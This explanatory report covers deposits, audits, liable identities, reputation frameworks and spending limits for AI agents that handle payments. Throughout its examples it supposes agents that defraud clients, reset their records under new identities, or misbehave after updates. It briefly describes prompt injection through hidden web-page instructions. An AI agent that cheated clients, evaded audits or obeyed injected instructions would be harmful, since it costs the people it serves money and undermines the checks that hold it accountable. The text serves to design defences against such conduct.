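For tiny payments, the paper recommends reviewing an agent once enough evidence about it has built up, instead of reviewing each payment. A client could also check a random sample of jobs. If each check costs $1.00, checking one job in 1,000 adds an average of a tenth of a cent per job. A bad job then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being punished, so under the deposit formula, an agent that gains one cent from each bad job must deposit more than $10.

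### Identities tied to a liable owner

A cryptographic key can show that the same party signed two messages, but not who that party is or how many other keys it has. Tying the key to a person or company gives the client someone to sue, whose assets may far exceed the deposit. It also makes whitewashing harder, because changing a legal identity takes more effort than opening a new wallet.

A system that knows who owns each agent can also link the records of all of an owner's agents. Like an owner of many hotels, an operator with many agents under its own name would then have more to lose from a scandal involving one of them.

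Mao and colleagues suggest that whoever deploys an agent should prove their legal identity at the start, and that the platform should monitor payments for money laundering. The law would treat the agent itself as an automated process, not a regulated party.

The value of an identity check depends on what it establishes. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an IETF draft that has not been adopted as a standard, makes agents eligible for financial transactions if they pass one of three checks. The owner can prove control of an organisation's internet domain, record the agent in a public log, or combine the domain check with a blockchain signature. None of these shows that a solvent company backs the agent. Another IETF draft treats identity and trust as separate layers, so confirming who an agent is doesn't imply that anyone should rely on it.

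Liability also helps only if a claim is worth pursuing. Nobody will sue over one cent, and recovering $200 from a company abroad may cost more than $200. An owner can run its agents through a company with no assets. Courts may struggle to decide whether the deployer, the platform or the model's developer is responsible. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* adds that electronic signatures and click-through agreements rest on the assumption that a person is on the other side.

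### AgentReputation

Chishti and colleagues combine several of these measures in AgentReputation, published in May 2026. Besides keeping a separate reputation card for each skill, the framework divides the system into three layers:

- In the functional layer, clients set tasks, agents carry them out and verifiers check the results.
- The reputation layer collects the evidence, updates the cards and decides which agents may do a job, what access they get and how closely to check them.
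- The storage layer keeps detailed files off the blockchain and puts short cryptographic fingerprints of them on it, so that nobody can alter a file unnoticed.

Keeping the layers apart lets designers change the scoring rule without rebuilding the record store. The reputation layer also applies stricter checks to riskier work. In the $10 million audit example, suppose the agent with 500 debugging tasks has also done ten audits, which only automated scanners checked. The system could refuse it the job or require a larger deposit from it than from the agent with 30 expert-reviewed audits. If the chosen agent later broke the rules, it would lose its deposit, its score would fall and its future work would be checked more closely.

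The framework ranks types of check by strength but doesn't give them the numerical weights needed to compute a score. Suppose an agent has passed 100 automated checks but failed three of five expert reviews. If one expert review counts as much as two automated checks, the agent's beta score is 105/112, or 0.94. If it counts as much as 20, the score is 141/202, or 0.70. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that measuring strength is an open problem.

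AgentReputation is so far only a proposal. The paper works through the audit example but reports no implementation or test.

### Limits on exposure

Since all these methods can fail, a relying party should also limit the cost of failure. One way is to make sure that a good score never unlocks more than an agent would lose by abusing it. Let *R* be the cost of replacing a ruined record with an equally good one under a new identity. The total that an agent can take before anyone stops it should then stay below:

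*p* · (*D* + *R*)

This uses the cost of a new record instead of the old record's future profits, because an agent that cheats loses those profits only briefly if it can replace its record cheaply.

Suppose a marketplace lists agents that book hotels with money clients pay in advance. An agent pays $20 to join and gives up $40 of profit while it builds a good record, so *R* is $60. Its deposit is $100, and the marketplace confirms and punishes 80% of frauds. The agent should therefore hold less than 0.8 × (100 + 60) = $128 of clients' money at any time. If it can serve four clients before the first complaint arrives, each client should advance it less than $32.

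For a single $200 booking, the marketplace could require a deposit of more than $190, since 0.8 × ($190 + $60) = $200. If the trip includes several hotels, the client could instead confirm each booking before paying for the next.

An attacker doesn't gain by splitting into ten identities, as long as each needs its own deposit and record, because taking ten times as much means risking ten times as much. But if records are cheap to fake, and *R* is only the $0.0027 that Xiong and colleagues give for a rating on Base, the limit falls from $128 to $80, almost all of which comes from the deposit. Without a deposit, the score could safely unlock only about a fifth of a cent. Flow-based ratings could support a higher limit because they set a minimum cost for faking a record, but only while their assumptions hold.

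Losing $160 won't deter an attacker who wants to cause harm, but the original cap still limits what the attacker can take to $128 per identity.

A limit on money doesn't stop an agent from reading a customer database or deleting files, so the relying party also has to restrict the agent's permissions. Mao and colleagues recommend permissions for one narrow task instead of standing access to a whole account. The booking agent could receive a payment credential that works once, at one hotel, for up to $32. Narrow permissions also limit the damage if an honest agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, an attack known as *prompt injection*.

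The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, similarly attaches to each payment a signed record of what the user authorised, which can include a spending cap. Hu and Rong note that this record proves the agent had permission, but not that its reasoning was correct.

Limits on individual agents can't prevent every large loss. Mao and colleagues warn that many agents built on similar models may react to the same false news in the same way. Together, the agents could crash a market even if each stayed within its own limit, so Mao and colleagues also recommend market-wide limits.

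An agent can also change after passing every entry check. Hu and Rong recommend a new probation period after a major update and a fresh assessment after a change of owner or a security incident, with random audits in between. In the booking example, clients can see whether they have a room. If the agents gave financial advice, clients might not recognise bad work, and the chance of punishment would depend on the audits. Auditing one job in ten would reduce the safe limit for a single job to 0.1 × $160 = $16. Auditing half would raise it to $80 but cost five times as much.
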